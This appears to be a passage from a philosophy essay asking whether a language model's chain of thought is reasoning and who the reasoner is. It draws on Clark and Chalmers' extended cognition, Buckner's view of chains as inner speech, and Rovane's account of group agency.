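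This reading is weakest in assuming a reasoner who lasts through the whole chain. The woman existed before she began the sum and can remember it afterwards, but philosophers disagree about whether anything in a language model lasts from one pass to the next. If nothing does, the chain is more like a sum written by strangers who each add a line and leave, and the letting agency is again the better comparison.

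Even when it is clear who is reasoning, philosophers disagree about whether the paper the reasoner writes on is part of the thinking. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) describes the view that mental states and processes sometimes extend outside our heads into objects around us, and gives calculating with pencil and paper as an example. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a well-known version of this view in 1998, using the video game Tetris as one example. Players can rotate a falling shape by 90 degrees in their heads, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds in all. They often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

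Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to believing with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it. They think it matters that Otto relies on the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and accepts its contents automatically. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously endorsed the entry in the past.

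A chain of thought does fairly well on the first three tests. Its text is available to every later pass, attention can reach it directly, and models often go along with it, as they did when Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes. But in the story, the belief belongs to Otto, not the notebook. If a chain is like a notebook, it forms part of a belief that some reasoner holds. Clark and Chalmers make this distinction less sharp, because they think Otto himself is best regarded as a system that includes the notebook. A reasoner could likewise include its chain, but the reasoner would still be more than the chain.

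The encyclopedia's examples of extended cognition also include a spouse who remembers your appointments for you. Several people can therefore take part in what may still be one person's thinking. Even the letting agency could be an example, if one clerk needed the answer and relied on the other for half of it.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes that a language model is only one component of a possible reasoner, like the part of a person that produces inner speech. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children talk to themselves because they haven't yet mastered talking to others. Lev Vygotsky thought that this talk helps them direct their own actions, as when a child recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace. He thought it eventually becomes silent but stays useful.

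One experiment that Buckner cites resembles the two-hop tests. Adults had to work out which way they were facing by combining the shape of their surroundings with other information. They did worse when they also had to repeat sentences, which occupied their inner speech. People, too, may need words to combine some kinds of information.

If a model's chain is inner speech, the thinker is a larger system with memory, perception and goals. Buckner describes a robot in which a language model proposes actions, while other networks describe in words what the camera shows and whether the last action succeeded. These descriptions all go into one running text. When the robot failed to lift a block and received a hint that it was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. It is natural to attribute this aim to the whole robot, because several of its parts contribute to the text.

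A language model trained only on text lacks most of those parts. Buckner therefore doubts that such a model can be a reasoner by itself, though he concedes that newer systems may not fit this description. On this view, the chain of a simple model would be inner speech without a thinker, which would weaken premise 3 even more than having the wrong thinker.

### Unity without separate members

Whether the passes are a group or a single reasoner may matter less than it seems. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, argues that individuals and groups become agents in the same way. On this view, an agent is just a set of thoughts and actions that belong together under a commitment to rational unity. That commitment is to resolve conflicts among beliefs, accept what they imply and rank options consistently, in order to judge what would be best, all things considered. Thoughts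 belong together because people take on projects that require such unity, not because of biology. A project can span a whole human life, part of one or parts of several.

Rovane gives the example of a philosophy department that wants a coherent PhD curriculum. If its members just argue and vote, and a student asks why a certain course is compulsory, they can only say that the vote went that way. If they instead pool all their thoughts on the matter and work out what these support together, the department can give a reason, which need not reflect any one member's reasoning. The pooled thoughts belong to the department's point of view, while the members keep separate points of view for their other projects.

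On Rovane's account, a group agent need not disagree with its members, and its members need not be agents with views of their own. Rovane doesn't discuss forward passes, but on this account it wouldn't matter that they have no opinions about the final row. Agents can also last for different lengths of time, so a chain isn't automatically too brief to be one.

Another part of Rovane's account would support attributing the inference to the last pass rather than to the whole chain, if a single pass could deliberate. Rovane argues that nobody can deliberate from someone else's commitments, because using a consideration as a basis for your own deliberation commits you to it. A pass that deliberated from "John Lennon" would therefore adopt it as a premise, and the inference would belong to that pass. But a pass that only retrieves the name of Lennon's wife shows no sign of deliberating.

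Rovane would judge a chain by whether its steps respond to one another as rational unity requires. The *Imagine* chain contains no conflict to resolve, so it gives little evidence either way. The chain about the base-16 number gives stronger evidence of unity, because the model detected and resolved the conflict between its two answers. But Rovane would also require commitment, which is more than a disposition to be consistent. Someone who has a commitment treats failure to live up to it as a reason for self-criticism. Training could produce a habit of rechecking without any such attitude, and the written text might look the same.

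Buckner notes that language models often waver between incompatible opinions when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong. A person who did this might be embarrassed to have it pointed out. A model can write an apology but may then change its opinion again when the user next objects. Consistency within one chain therefore does not necessarily show a commitment that lasts through the conversation.

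Even if a chain did meet Rovane's standard, the agent would probably include more than the chain. For Rovane, an agent's project determines its boundary, and the project here is to answer the user's question. That includes interpreting the question, giving the answer and perhaps defending it later. The agent's activity would then continue past the marker that separates the model's reasoning from its reply.
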